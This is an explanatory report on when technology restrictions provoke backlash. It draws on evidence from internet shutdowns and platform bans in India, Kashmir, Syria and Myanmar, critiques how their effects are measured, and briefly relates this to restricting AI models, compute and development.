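# When technology restrictions provoke backlash, and what that implies for restricting AI

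## What counts as backlash, and how the effects of a ban are measured

Governments try to prevent harm by cutting off mobile internet during riots, blocking social networks, barring particular chatbots and limiting who may buy the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts 40 countries where authorities blocked messaging or social media platforms in 2025. Some of those blocks drew little outside attention, while Nepal's set off mass protests and the prime minister resigned within days. A lack of protest does not always mean that a restriction has succeeded, since people may keep quiet because they accept the rule or because they have found an easy way round it.

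Backlash means opposition that a restriction causes, such as protest, lost votes, lawsuits, retaliation or deliberate defiance. If a crowd was already on the street when the government cut the internet, only the protesters who came out because of the cut count as backlash.

Judging a restriction means asking whether the targeted harm fell, how many people got round the rule, how much legitimacy the authority lost and how long the restriction lasted. Circumvention is continued use of the restricted thing by the people or firms that the authority wanted to stop. It often involves a VPN (virtual private network), which hides the user's location by routing traffic through another place. Displacement is a move to an unrestricted substitute, which may cause the same harm. An authority loses legitimacy when the public stops believing that it has the right to make a rule and deserves to be obeyed.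 Durability is how long a restriction stays both in force and enforced, since a ban can formally remain in force for years after officials stop applying it.

### Whom a restriction binds

Some restrictions take a service away from people who already use it. In an internet shutdown, an authority deliberately cuts or severely slows internet or mobile service in an area. A platform ban is an order that makes one or more named online services unavailable while the rest of the internet works. The order usually goes to network operators, but users lose the service and notice within minutes.

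Other restrictions apply to suppliers. A model ban makes a particular AI model or chatbot unavailable to a population, and a compute restriction limits the chips or data centres that companies use to train and run AI. Restrictions on developers include an AI pause, which is an agreed or imposed halt to the development of more capable AI systems, and a slowdown, which is a weaker form of a pause.

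Who loses something, and how soon, affects the form opposition takes. A shutdown can anger millions of people in an afternoon. A limit on chip sales falls first on a few companies, which are more likely to sue or lobby than to protest in the streets. A pause withholds systems the public has never used. Supplier bans may also fail to stop people from using an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are published and anyone with enough hardware can keep running a copy even if the developer is later ordered to withdraw it.

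### Why people resist a rule, and why they accept one

One explanation of resistance is psychological reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. When people believe they are free to do something and that freedom is threatened, they feel a drive to get it back, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* illustrates this with an experiment by Thomas Hammock and Brehm, who let children expect a choice of candy bars and then threatened that choice. Reactance should be stronger when the freedom is more important or the threat is more severe.

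*Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) tested reactance theory on a real ban. From January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, prohibited the sale, possession or use of phosphate detergents to reduce water pollution. Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, which had no ban, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most in the previous six months. The Miami women gave higher ratings on all seven qualities. For stain removal, their ratings averaged 8.00 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.96 in Tampa. They were also less inclined to agree that government should play an important role in protecting water.

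That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Mazis had no ratings from before the ban. Miami residents may have liked phosphates more all along. Mazis also conceded that using a less effective product for a few weeks could have raised people's opinion of the old one, without any reactance.

A comparison within Miami avoids both problems fairly well. One manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying their usual brand, while 44 had to switch to an unfamiliar one. Both groups now used phosphate-free powder. The women who switched rated it lower (6.14 against 7.41 for stain removal), and 71% of them believed it cost more to use, compared with 30% of the women who kept their brand. The two groups had almost identical opinions of the banned detergents. Resentment was mainly toward the replacement, which is not quite the forbidden-fruit effect usually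 associated with reactance. Mazis suspected that most women had been too satisfied with their old detergent for its rating to rise much further.

A familiar substitute may soften the reaction to a ban. Some Miami residents didn't want any substitute, so they stocked up on detergent before the deadline or smuggled it in from neighbouring counties.

Mazis left open how long reactance lasts. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) studied this in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, using survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 participants. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), the surveys covered workplace smoking bans in several European countries, seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands. In the experiments, the researchers told half the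 participants that a measure, such as a vaccine mandate or a meat tax, was about to start, and the other half that it had been in place for a year.

Reactance was much stronger before a measure took effect than after. People first focused on what they personally stood to lose, then gave more weight to the benefit to society once the rule was in place. Stressing that benefit in advance reduced the initial reaction.

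This is the best evidence that opposition to a new rule fades, but it may not apply to every ban. These measures are meant to provide a public benefit that most people can recognise, and none of them takes away a means of talking to family or running a business. The finding also depends on the rule staying in force. If a government backs down in the first week, it can't learn whether opposition would have faded.

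Reactance can also affect matters the rule does not cover. Anger at a mandate, for example, can make people less willing to take other protective measures. In the experiments in *Vaccination policy reactance*, participants imagined either voluntary or compulsory COVID-19 vaccination, then reported their annoyance and their intention to get a flu vaccine.

Procedural justice offers a different account, in which people follow rules largely because they think the authorities make and apply them fairly, even when the outcome goes against them. Much of the original evidence comes from Chicago, where the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 residents by telephone in 1984 and interviewed about half of them again a year later. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler used interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or courts, and found that perceived fairness strongly affected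 both their satisfaction with the outcome and their opinion of the authorities. Tyler also compared several possible reasons for everyday compliance, including the perceived risk of breaking the law. Looking back on that work in *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler reported that people's views of an authority's legitimacy and of the law's morality both influenced compliance.

Chan, Bradford and Stott later confirmed the correlation in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, which pooled 123 studies with 200,966 participants and found that people who considered the police fair also tended to consider them legitimate. But the influence could run the other way, since someone who already trusts the police may see the same roadside stop as fairer than someone who distrusts them would.

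Trials that change how officers behave are more informative. The review *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* covers programmes in which police used dialogue built on at least one principle of fair procedure. Satisfaction, confidence, compliance and cooperation all improved by statistically significant amounts. Legitimacy also improved, but not significantly. Fair treatment therefore seems to improve compliance, although it is less certain that it does so by changing legitimacy. People blocked from a website don't deal with an officer, so the nearest equivalents for a ban would be published reasons, advance notice and a working appeal, which the policing trials did not test.

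If reactance dominates, even a fair ban will annoy people, whereas if procedural justice dominates, a fair process should prevent much of the trouble. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports a small laboratory experiment that bears directly on this. Participants who faced an illegitimate restriction scored 3.84 on a measure of reactance, compared with 3.78 for those who faced a legitimate one and 2.19 for an unrestricted control group. Legitimacy made no detectable difference to the immediate feeling, but it may still affect what people do next, such as whether they comply while grumbling or join a protest.

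### How much harm a block removes

A ban has to reduce the harm it targets, whether or not anyone protests, and it can fall short at several points. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a social network causes 100 units of harm a year.

- The block reaches 80 units. The other 20 arise in places or on connections that the order does not cover.
- A quarter of the 80 escape through circumvention, which leaves 60.
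- A third of those 60 move to a substitute service and continue there.
- The block removes the remaining 40.

In general, harm removed = H × r × (1 − c) × (1 − d), where H is the original harm, r the share that the block reaches, c the share of that which escapes through circumvention, and d the share of the rest that moves elsewhere. Here that is 100 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67, or about 40. None of the three losses is very large on its own, but together they leave about 60 units of harm in place. The formula can also help identify where extra effort would be most useful. Extending the block to all 100 units would raise the harm removed to 50, while closing off the substitute would raise it to 60.

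The net reduction in harm is the original 40 units minus any harm caused by backlash. If the block provokes 10 new units of harm, the net reduction is 30. If it provokes 50, the country is worse off than before.

The people who get round a block are often not the typical users that the simple version assumes, because those with most to gain from the harmful activity have the strongest reason to find another route. In 2025 Thai authorities cut internet, phone and electricity links to areas just across the border in Myanmar to try to shut down online fraud operations. Rosson and Anthonio report that the fraud centres switched to satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a large markup. A count of disconnected households would have made the cuts look very effective, even though the fraud centres still had power and internet access.

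### Why before-and-after figures mislead

None of these quantities is easy to observe. The most obvious method is to compare the level of harm before and after a ban, but this is particularly unreliable for shutdowns because authorities tend to order them when unrest is already rising. Critics blame the shutdown if violence keeps rising, and officials take credit if it falls, though either might have happened without the shutdown.

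Selection bias arises here because places that get a shutdown differ from those that do not in ways that also affect the outcome. In *Net Loss*, Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) looked for predictors of shutdowns in 92 countries. The strongest predictor was a previous shutdown, which raised the likelihood of another by 21.1 percentage points. Each additional report of a riot raised the likelihood of a shutdown by roughly 3.4%.

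A researcher's choice of cases can also introduce selection bias. Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, examined African shutdowns that began when people were already protesting, and found that protest generally either spiked or continued much as before. This is good evidence that shutdowns do not reliably stop protests, but it cannot establish that they make protests worse. Rydzak and colleagues did not set out to show a statistical link.

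A better approach is to compare the affected place with a similar one that the authorities left alone. Economists call this difference-in-differences. In another invented example, officials cut off one district and leave its neighbour connected:

| | Incidents before | Incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District cut off | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Similar district left connected | 10 | 12 | +2 |
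| Estimated effect of the shutdown | | | +2 |

A before-and-after comparison would blame the shutdown for four extra incidents. But the connected district also got worse, by two, so the estimate attributes only the other two to the shutdown. (Mazis, in these terms, had the "after" column for Miami and Tampa but not the "before" column.)

The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the shutdown, both districts would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the two moved together in earlier months, which makes the assumption more believable but cannot prove it. Suppose the police had good intelligence that the first district was heading for 16 incidents. Then the shutdown prevented two incidents, even though the calculation attributes two additional incidents to it. The connected district also has to be unaffected by the shutdown. If people travel there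 to protest or to get online, some of its incidents are effects of the shutdown, and the comparison is no longer valid.

When no single place is similar enough to the restricted one, researchers can use synthetic control. They combine several unrestricted places into a weighted average that closely matches the restricted place's record before the ban, then estimate the ban's effect as the gap between the two afterward.

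Tagat and colleagues used another technique, instrumental variables, to estimate economic losses. It requires something that makes a shutdown more likely but affects the economy only through the shutdown. They used elections and experts' ratings of each government's technical ability to cut access. The ratings are a debatable choice, because states that are better able to cut access probably differ in other ways that affect growth.

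The estimated cost of a shutdown, $86.58 per person for each additional day, also looks too large. Average output in the countries with shutdowns was about $7,500 per person a year, or roughly $20 a day, so one day offline would have to destroy more than four days' output. Unless the damage continues long after reconnection, the estimate probably includes some effects of other differences between these countries and the rest.

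### How many shutdowns there are

The most widely used count of internet shutdowns comes from Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against all of them. It recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases, and protests triggered another 64.

Access Now defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes internet or electronic communications "inaccessible or effectively unusable" for a particular population or place. It counts only disruptions that last more than an hour and have an identifiable cause. Besides official orders to cut service in an area, the definition includes platform bans, as well as cyberattacks and air strikes that knock out networks. Platform blocks rose from 58 in 2023 to 94 in 2025, a bigger increase than in the overall total, so the growth in shutdowns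 seems to come more from blocked apps than from severed connections.

The total is best read as a count of decisions. Five separate government decisions during a month of protests add five, while a single policy of cutting access throughout an exam season adds one. A block that lasts for years adds one for each calendar year, as much as a single two-hour cut adds.

Shutdown counts also depend on how easily shutdowns can be documented. Myanmar had the most recorded shutdowns in 2025, with 95, and Access Now believes many local cuts there in recent years have gone undocumented because independent verification has become so difficult. India came second with 65, and its record is unusually complete, partly because its courts have required the authorities to publish their shutdown orders.

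## Internet shutdowns in India

In India, a single senior civil servant can order an internet shutdown. Under the current rules, reproduced by the legal database Legitquest, the national government's Home Secretary and the official who runs each state's home department have this power. The Telecommunications Act 2023 allows a shutdown only in a public emergency or for public safety, and only if it is necessary or expedient for a listed purpose, such as public order or the security of the state, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*.

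These grounds remain vague, as Gani argues in *Between Security and Rights* (2026), a teaching case for policy students. Telecom companies must obey at once and can cut service within minutes, so officials face few practical obstacles. Shutdowns cover a state, a district or a town rather than the whole country. Gani cites a count of 920 shutdowns between 2016 and 2025.

Section 144 of the criminal procedure code let district magistrates act against anything likely to cause a riot or disturb the peace, but officials have used it for much more than riots. In 2018 they suspended the internet in Jodhpur for two days to prevent cheating in a police recruitment exam. A businessman who had lost money from repeated shutdowns sued, and the Rajasthan High Court ruled that an exam is not a public emergency. *Internet Shutdowns* (Sarkar, Matam and Grover, 2020) describes the case and the law.

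### The Anuradha Bhasin ruling

In January 2020 the Supreme Court decided *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a challenge to the shutdown that had begun in Kashmir five months earlier. The court held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, and that a suspension must be necessary, proportionate, temporary and transparent. The rules at the time set no maximum length for a suspension, but the court ruled out indefinite ones, as the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, notes in *A Draft to Disconnect* (2024). The judges told the government to review its restrictions in Kashmir within a week but declined to declare the shutdown illegal, citing cross-border terrorism.

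Since November 2024, governments in India have had to publish every suspension order with its reasons, area and duration, which cannot exceed 15 days, according to Agrawal (2024), in *Any order suspending telecom services must be public*. Business Standard reported that the draft rules also gave a committee of senior officials five days to decide whether an order was lawful. That may be too slow to matter, because Foote (2018), in *Digital Repression and Conflict Violence*, found that the average shutdown lasted about three days, so many would end before the committee had to decide. IFF also objected that the committee would hear only from the authority behind the order, and not from the people it affected.

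The 15-day limit applies to each order, and authorities can evidently issue one order after another. A similar limit already existed in 2023, when the north-eastern state of Manipur lost its internet for 212 days, with one three-day break. The 212-day figure comes from *Personal Experience and Public Support for Internet Shutdowns in Rural India*, by Garimella, Karekurve-Ramachandra and Collis.

*Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024*, a critique by SFLC.in, another digital rights group, calls for retired judges and other independent members on the review committees, and for automatic judicial review of any shutdown longer than 24 hours. SFLC.in also found that in December 2025 the state of Assam cut service in two districts under rules that no longer applied.

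Courts can be more effective when they act while a shutdown is still going on. In December 2019 the high court in Assam told the state government to lift a shutdown in Guwahati, which ended after about a week. The Supreme Court's ruling seems to have improved the paperwork more than it prevented long shutdowns. The yearly number of shutdowns fell from 116 in 2023 to 65 in 2025, but that was several years after the ruling and could have many other causes.

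### Whether shutdowns reduce violence

Three studies of India suggest that internet shutdowns fail to calm violence and may make it worse, though some of the studies handle selection bias much better than others.

Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, examined protests and riots during shutdowns in Indian states. (A *bandh* is a general strike.) Shutdowns were associated much more strongly with increases in violent collective action than with increases in non-violent action. Rydzak's explanation is that a peaceful protest takes much more communication and coordination than a riot, so people who lose their connection may turn from protesting to rioting, which would be a kind of displacement.

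If this were the main mechanism, shutdowns should affect organised protests more than leaderless ones, but Rydzak found only weak effects on both. Non-violent action tended to increase when state violence accompanied a shutdown, which makes the results harder to interpret. The data recorded only the state where each shutdown occurred. In Uttar Pradesh, which has about 250 million people, a riot could be hundreds of kilometres from the district that had lost service.

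Foote reported much larger numbers in a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Foote compiled a list of 152 shutdowns from 2016 to 2018, totalling 491 days, and matched them with a database of about 30,000 protests, riots and military operations that included 2,763 deaths. Foote compared deaths across Indian states using Poisson regression, a method for modelling counts of relatively rare events, and adjusted for protests, military violence and how long each place had been peaceful.

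The estimated coefficient for the day after a shutdown was 0.912. In a Poisson model, this means deaths were about 2.5 times (e^0.912) as high as on an otherwise similar day that did not follow a shutdown.

The association does not show that the shutdowns caused those deaths. The models contain no term for lasting differences between states, so the association may largely reflect Kashmir's large share of both the deaths and the shutdowns. Deaths can also lead to shutdowns. In one of Foote's own examples, WhatsApp and Instagram were blocked in the Kashmir Valley after government forces killed a militant, and that killing could easily lead to more deaths whether or not people had their apps.

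The timing adds to the doubt, because the effect of a typical three-day shutdown should fade. By the same calculation, deaths were about 1.7 times as high two days after a shutdown, but 2.4 times as high after seven days. A multiplier that rises again after a week seems more likely to reflect long-running violence in the area than an effect of the shutdown.

### A comparison inside the same district

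*Disconnecting Dissent*, a preliminary paper by Schiller (2024), uses a cleverer comparison. When officials order a shutdown, the phone towers inside the district stop working. But some rural towers have a range of up to 70 kilometres, so parts of the district may still get a signal from neighbouring districts. Sarkar and colleagues report that during a 100-day shutdown in Darjeeling in 2017, journalists sent stories from the few spots that could catch a signal from the neighbouring state of Sikkim.

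Schiller used tower records to find subdistricts where outside signals covered at least half the area, and made these the control group. The treatment group was bordering subdistricts under the same shutdown order but without this coverage. Both groups had the same unrest and the same decision to cut access, which removes much of the selection problem. Schiller then used difference-in-differences to compare riots in the week before and the week after each shutdown.

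The data initially included more than 500 shutdowns between 2012 and 2022, but only 214 had unrest in both treatment and control subdistricts. Excluding Kashmir, the comparison covered 128 treatment and 102 control subdistricts.

Riots fell in both groups, by an average of 0.46 per subdistrict where people could still get a signal and by about 0.21 where they could not. The difference of 0.25 is the estimated effect of losing access, and it is what Schiller means by writing that shutdowns increase riots. An official who watched only the disconnected area would see riots decline and could believe that the shutdown had worked.

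Schiller found no detectable effect on protests, armed battles or state violence. The result for riots is fairly uncertain. It is statistically significant at the 5% level in the main analysis, but only at the 10% level in a stricter calculation that allows for repeated observations of the same subdistrict.

A more serious problem is that the comparison requires unrest in both groups, so it leaves out any shutdown that kept a whole area quiet. If officials correctly expected a riot and prevented it by cutting the internet in advance, the data would not include that success. The estimate is therefore better evidence about shutdowns that accompany unrest than about those that prevent it.

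The study also has smaller weaknesses. A signal on a coverage map does not prove that people could get online, and the check that the two groups were following the same trend uses only one week of earlier data. The control subdistricts also had more people, about 636,000 on average against 465,000, so their riot numbers could have fallen by more, though the two groups had similar numbers of riots beforehand. But people may have travelled to places with a signal to protest, which would make the estimate too low.

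It isn't clear that the extra riots count as backlash. Fewer than 0.5% of the protest descriptions mentioned the shutdown. Schiller suspects the main cause was disorder, since people still had grievances but organisers had lost the means to direct them. Rumours may also have played a part. In Darjeeling, false reports of casualties spread after clashes with the police, while reliable local media struggled to work.

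Schiller's study deserves the most weight of the three because of its design. It supports Rydzak's finding that shutdowns affect violent action more than peaceful protest, but gives little support to Foote's much larger effect. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Foote counted deaths and included Kashmir, while Schiller counted riots outside Kashmir. Some shutdowns in other countries suppressed protest, but none of these three studies found a reliable reduction in violence in India. They also provide little evidence on whether unrest moves somewhere else. *Digital and Physical Repression* (Miner 2024), a dissertation at the University of California, Davis, examines the spread of protests and election violence.

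### The case for cutting access

Officials usually say they want to stop rumours and inflammatory videos from bringing more people onto the streets. This concern is reasonable, and *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet* (Adhya, 2026), a University of Kent discussion paper, provides some of the best evidence for it, although it concerns the economic damage from riots rather than their number.

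Adhya studied Hindu-Muslim riots between 2019 and 2023, using the brightness of towns and villages at night to measure economic activity. Adhya scored each place's exposure to riots, with the highest scores at the site of a riot and lower scores farther away. Internet speed was measured by latency, the time a signal takes to travel to a server and back, so lower latency means a faster connection.

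Prosperous places may have both faster internet and more riots, so a simple comparison could mislead. Adhya therefore used an instrumental variable for each. The instrument for riots was whether an important Hindu festival fell on a Friday, the Muslim day of communal prayer, when disputes over public space are more likely. The instrument for internet speed was variation in lightning, which interferes with mobile signals.

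A 0.1-point increase in riot exposure reduced night-time light by 19.61% the following year, and faster internet made the loss worse. Each one-millisecond reduction in delay strengthened the negative effect by an estimated 1.2 to 5.1 percentage points. Adhya attributes this to hostile messages, which travel further on a fast connection and discourage Hindus and Muslims from doing business with each other. After violence in Nuh, Haryana, in 2023, for example, some posts called for a boycott of Muslim businesses. Riots also led to more negative news about relations between the two communities, and this effect was stronger where mobile internet was faster.

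The exact size of the effect is doubtful. Adhya acknowledges that the instruments may be weak, meaning that they predict riots and internet speed only loosely. Also, the headline figure of 19.61% is the estimated loss at zero latency, which no network achieves. At the average latency in the data, about 57 milliseconds, the same equation gives a loss of about 6%. At about 78 milliseconds the loss disappears, and on slower connections riots would seem to help the economy. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that we cannot use the equation to predict what would happen with no internet at all.

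Even if the general finding is right, it supports only the first step in the argument for shutdowns, that faster internet may help hatred spread. But a shutdown also takes away accurate news, contact with relatives and the means to run a business. A few days offline may only delay hostile messages that go on circulating for months. Adhya also didn't compare places where officials cut access with places where they didn't. Schiller did, and found that losing access was associated with more riots.

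### Kashmir, August 2019 to February 2021

India's best-known shutdown began as the government prepared to end the special autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, a region that Pakistan also claims and where an insurgency has gone on for decades. The government expected strong opposition. On the evening of 4 August 2019 it cut communications for about 12.5 million people, and over the following days it revoked the region's autonomy and divided it into two territories under closer national control. Gani describes how service returned in stages:

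| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2019 | Authorities suspend mobile and fixed internet, phone calls, text messages and cable television |
| 14 October 2019 | Voice calls return for customers with postpaid mobile contracts, but texts and the internet stay off |
| 14 January 2020 | Slow 2G mobile internet returns in five of Jammu's ten districts, and hospitals, banks and government agencies get broadband, with access limited to 150 approved websites |
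| 5 February 2021 | The shutdown ends after 552 days |

The shutdown usually described as lasting 18 months therefore included different levels of restriction. People had almost no internet for the first 158 days, then a slow and restricted service that gradually expanded. The January changes came four days after the Supreme Court's ruling, but high-speed internet stayed off for another year.

Over the first five months the region lost more than $2.4 billion in revenue and 500,000 jobs, according to estimates that Gani cites. The shutdown did not cause all of these losses. The government had also banned public gatherings, sent in tens of thousands of security personnel and detained political leaders and activists. Even shops with working card machines would have lost sales if customers could not safely reach them.

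A loss of $2.4 billion among 12.5 million people over 150 days comes to about $1.30 per person per day. Although this includes the effects of the wider lockdown, it is a small fraction of the $86.58 that Tagat and colleagues estimated across countries. The comparison is rough because lost revenue and lost output are different measures, but the gap is another reason to distrust the larger number.

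Some of the harm is hard to put a price on. The region's 2.8 million students lost access to online lessons and study materials. Doctors could not contact specialists or search medical databases. Sarkar and colleagues report that when an earthquake struck in September 2019, residents of the affected areas could not reach basic disaster services and their relatives elsewhere could not call them.

The shutdown's effect on violence is much harder to determine. Foote's data end in 2018, too early to cover it. Schiller left Kashmir out, as Rydzak had done, because its shutdowns overlap, vary in severity and can last for many months. Its residents also have unusual experience of living without a connection and may already know how to organise offline, so results from elsewhere in India may not apply to them.

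A count of incidents also would not show whether the blackout prevented violence or caused more. If protests fell after 4 August, the soldiers, detentions and ban on gatherings could each explain the fall. The blackout also made it difficult for journalists to report, so a low count might partly reflect missing reports. Kashmir shows that a democracy can keep a severe restriction in place for a long time, but it doesn't provide good evidence of either effect on violence.

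### What shutdowns do to public opinion

Shutdowns seem to have damaged Indian authorities' legitimacy less than these losses might suggest. In a 2022 national survey, 56% of respondents supported shutdowns. Garimella and colleagues wanted to know whether going without the internet might change people's minds. In August 2024 they paid 246 people in villages in Uttar Pradesh 1,000 rupees (about $12) each to stay offline for 48 hours. Surveyors set a very low data limit on the participants' phones and later checked how much data they had used.

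Support for shutdowns was 83.7% beforehand and 87.4% afterwards, a net change of nine people that was not statistically significant (p = 0.137). One participant reasoned that if the government banned the internet, "that must be for our benefit only". Slightly fewer people said they were happy afterwards, and 27% of participants described the two days as a bad experience. Some missed online payments or contact with friends, but others enjoyed spending more time with their families.

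The study had no control group, so it could not separate the effect of being offline from other changes during those two days or from the effect of answering the same questions twice. The participants were also far from typical. Only about one in ten people approached agreed to take part, and the study excluded anyone who needed the internet for work during the two days. Of those who took part, 93% were men, 99% were Hindu and 65% supported the Bharatiya Janata Party, which governed both the state and the country.

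More importantly, the experiment reproduced the inconvenience of a shutdown without the compulsion. Participants had agreed to disconnect, knew when their service would return and could reconnect in an emergency, so they had little reason to feel reactance. Going offline for two days in an ordinary week is also very different from being unable to contact a relative during a riot. Still, the result suggests that brief inconvenience alone won't turn committed supporters against shutdowns.

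Views also seemed to depend on the shutdown's purpose. After the two days, support rose by about four percentage points for shutdowns to prevent religious riots, but fell by about three points for exams and five for elections. None of these changes was statistically significant, but they are consistent with people tolerating a restriction more readily when they think it prevents serious harm.

Shutdowns can also limit people's ability to express any opposition they feel. In *Measuring the Political and Social Implications of Government-Initiated Cyber Shutdowns*, Shandler (2018) asked participants with and without simulated internet access to complete tasks related to political participation. Those without access were significantly less able to complete them. In a second experiment, Shandler tracked internet users in several countries during real shutdowns to see whether they could get around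 the block and whether online participation had replaced older forms of political activity.

Shandler measured what people could do, and Garimella and colleagues measured their opinions. People may therefore be silent during a shutdown only because they have lost the means to object.

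## Internet shutdowns in Syria, Myanmar, Iran and African countries

Some governments shut down the internet to take away people's means of objecting. A government willing to use force may consider a shutdown successful even when violence rises, as long as protests shrink or the army gains ground. It will usually give the public a different reason for the shutdown.

Mustafa, in *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology*, used Access Now's records to compare the official and likely reasons for national shutdowns, slowdowns and platform bans between 2016 and 2019. Governments that gave a reason most often cited national security or counterterrorism. Access Now thought the real reason was most often control of information. It campaigns against shutdowns, so its judgement of motives isn't neutral, but some official explanations are hard to believe. Rydzak and colleagues recount that in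 2016 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, blamed a "jammed up" mobile network for a shutdown that ran from sundown to sunrise every night for a month.

### The official reason: preventing terrorism

Mustafa also tested whether shutdowns reduce terrorism, in a report for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic research project. Mustafa combined the shutdown records with daily deaths and injuries from terrorist attacks in 146 countries. The analysis used a fixed-effects regression, which compares each country with itself over time, and adjusted for the year, month and type of attack.

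Days with a national shutdown or slowdown had about 1.8 more deaths than other days, but the standard error was 1.6, so the data are compatible with anything from about one death fewer to five more. There was also no significant relationship between shutdowns or slowdowns and injuries, or between bans on Facebook, Twitter or WhatsApp and deaths.

Mustafa argues that this lack of effect is informative because governments often send out more police when they cut the internet, which should make shutdowns look more effective than they are. But officials may also cut access when they expect an attack, which would make shutdowns look less effective. Mustafa had no data on security measures and cautions against drawing causal conclusions.

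An earlier study of Pakistan by Mustafa found that terrorist attacks declined on the day of a shutdown and increased the day after. The shutdowns seem to have delayed attacks and may not have reduced the total number. A government that wants to protect one parade might still be satisfied with that result.

### Syria: blackouts and military offensives

In 2011, the first year of the Syrian uprising, about two-thirds of the country's networks disappeared from the global internet within half an hour. The government had cut mobile and broadband networks but left its own online, according to SyriaUntold's *Keeping Syria connected during war*.

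Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared nationwide blackouts with daily documented killings by the Syrian government. Killings were significantly higher around blackouts, especially in areas where government forces were fighting armed opponents. Kelberg, in *War in the age of the smartphone*, quotes the main estimates: violence rose by 26.3% on the day before a blackout, by 8.6% during it, and by an average of almost 47% over the whole time window. The last figure is larger than the other two, so it can't be the average of those two.

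Gohdes described the checks on this result in an interview, *Syria* (Myers West, 2015). The data covered March 2011 to September 2013, when violence varied greatly from month to month, so blackouts might have coincided with violent periods by chance. Gohdes ran placebo tests, moving each blackout to a false date up to 30 days earlier or later and repeating the analysis. There was no effect at the false dates.

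Killings also didn't rise after blackouts ended. This counts against the idea that blackouts provoked new protests, which the government then suppressed. The results held when the analysis left out a November 2012 blackout, which the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had attributed to a failed American hacking operation.

The Syrian government may have cut the internet to hide atrocities. To test this, Gohdes estimated how many deaths had gone undocumented before and during blackouts, and found no systematic change. Gohdes acknowledged in Good Authority that the government might have tried to conceal killings and failed.

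Gohdes prefers a military explanation. Rebels used phones to coordinate attacks, persuade soldiers to defect and locate targets, so a blackout at the start of an offensive could give the army an advantage. The rise in killings on the day before a blackout fits this explanation, since an offensive may begin shortly before the army cuts access.

The placebo tests make coincidence unlikely, but they can't separate the blackout's effect from the offensive's. Gohdes doesn't claim that they can, and describes blackouts as part of a larger campaign of repression. The data also don't show whether the blackouts helped the government. Kelberg takes the higher death counts as a sign that they did, but a failed offensive could kill just as many people. A better test would be whether rebels launched fewer attacks or lost more territory.

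A shutdown can also deprive a government of information. Later research by Gohdes covered more than 65,000 lethal government attacks on civilians between 2013 and 2015 (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020, *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression*). The government's violence was more indiscriminate where it limited internet access and more targeted where it allowed access, according to Hertie School's *the connection between internet accessibility and state violence*.

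Surveillance is one likely reason, because officials can use online activity to identify opponents. But the government also controlled the better-connected regions more firmly, and may have rewarded loyal areas with internet access. It would have had less reason to shell those places whether or not it could monitor people there.

### Myanmar: fewer protests, for a while

Myanmar provides better evidence that a shutdown can suppress protest. The army seized power on 1 February 2021 and soon blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Political Violence at a Glance's *Digitally Fueled Civil Resistance and Repression in Myanmar* reports that people turned to VPNs and encrypted messaging apps, and that the blocks seemed only to delay the growth of protest. Six weeks after the coup, the army ordered telecom companies to block all mobile data nationwide.

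Fertig, in *Technology of liberation or control?*, studied that second, much more complete restriction. It applied everywhere, leaving no unaffected region for comparison, but townships with good mobile coverage lost more internet access than those with little or none. Fertig modelled how radio signals spread across the terrain to estimate how many people in each township had reliable internet, then compared these estimates with records of protests and violence and with more than 17 million Facebook posts.

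After the shutdown began, daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25%. To separate the shutdown's effect from other changes that month, Fertig used difference-in-differences to compare better- and worse-connected townships. For every additional 10,000 people with internet access in a township, protests fell by a further 8–9% in the following weeks. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians showed no corresponding change.

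The parallel-trends assumption may not hold here. If soldiers cracked down hardest in well-connected cities during the same weeks, the crackdown would explain some of the decline. Still, the comparison is stronger evidence than a national decline alone, and it suggests that the army achieved one of its probable aims without reducing violence.

During later shutdowns, Facebook activity still fell most in well-connected townships, but the effect on protests was no longer significant. Fertig attributes this to the army having made the internet less useful to its opponents. Police arrested growing numbers of people for political posts, while army supporters filled Facebook with propaganda and threats. Political posts became a smaller share of the total, and more of them contained pro-military language. Once people were too frightened to organise online, shutdowns took away little that could help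 them protest.

Changes in the law probably added to the fear. The army made criticism of the government a crime with severe penalties, according to the *Myanmar Internet Briefing Paper*. But the effect may also have been weaker because earlier repression had already stopped most demonstrations, leaving fewer for later shutdowns to prevent.

*Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023) found a similar change over time across 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. Until 2010, protests in non-democracies became more frequent as a larger share of the population went online. After 2010 this relationship disappeared, although growth in mobile subscriptions still increased protests slightly. The study attributes the change to governments learning to censor and monitor the internet. It measures internet access rather than shutdowns, so it supports Fertig's mechanism only indirectly.

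According to Freedom House, Myanmar's army continued to impose local shutdowns and began blocking VPNs in May 2024. These restrictions haven't pacified the country. IPA's *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, a summary of Fertig's research, reports that internet access was associated in the long run with more political violence and more military control.

### African countries: what protesters did instead

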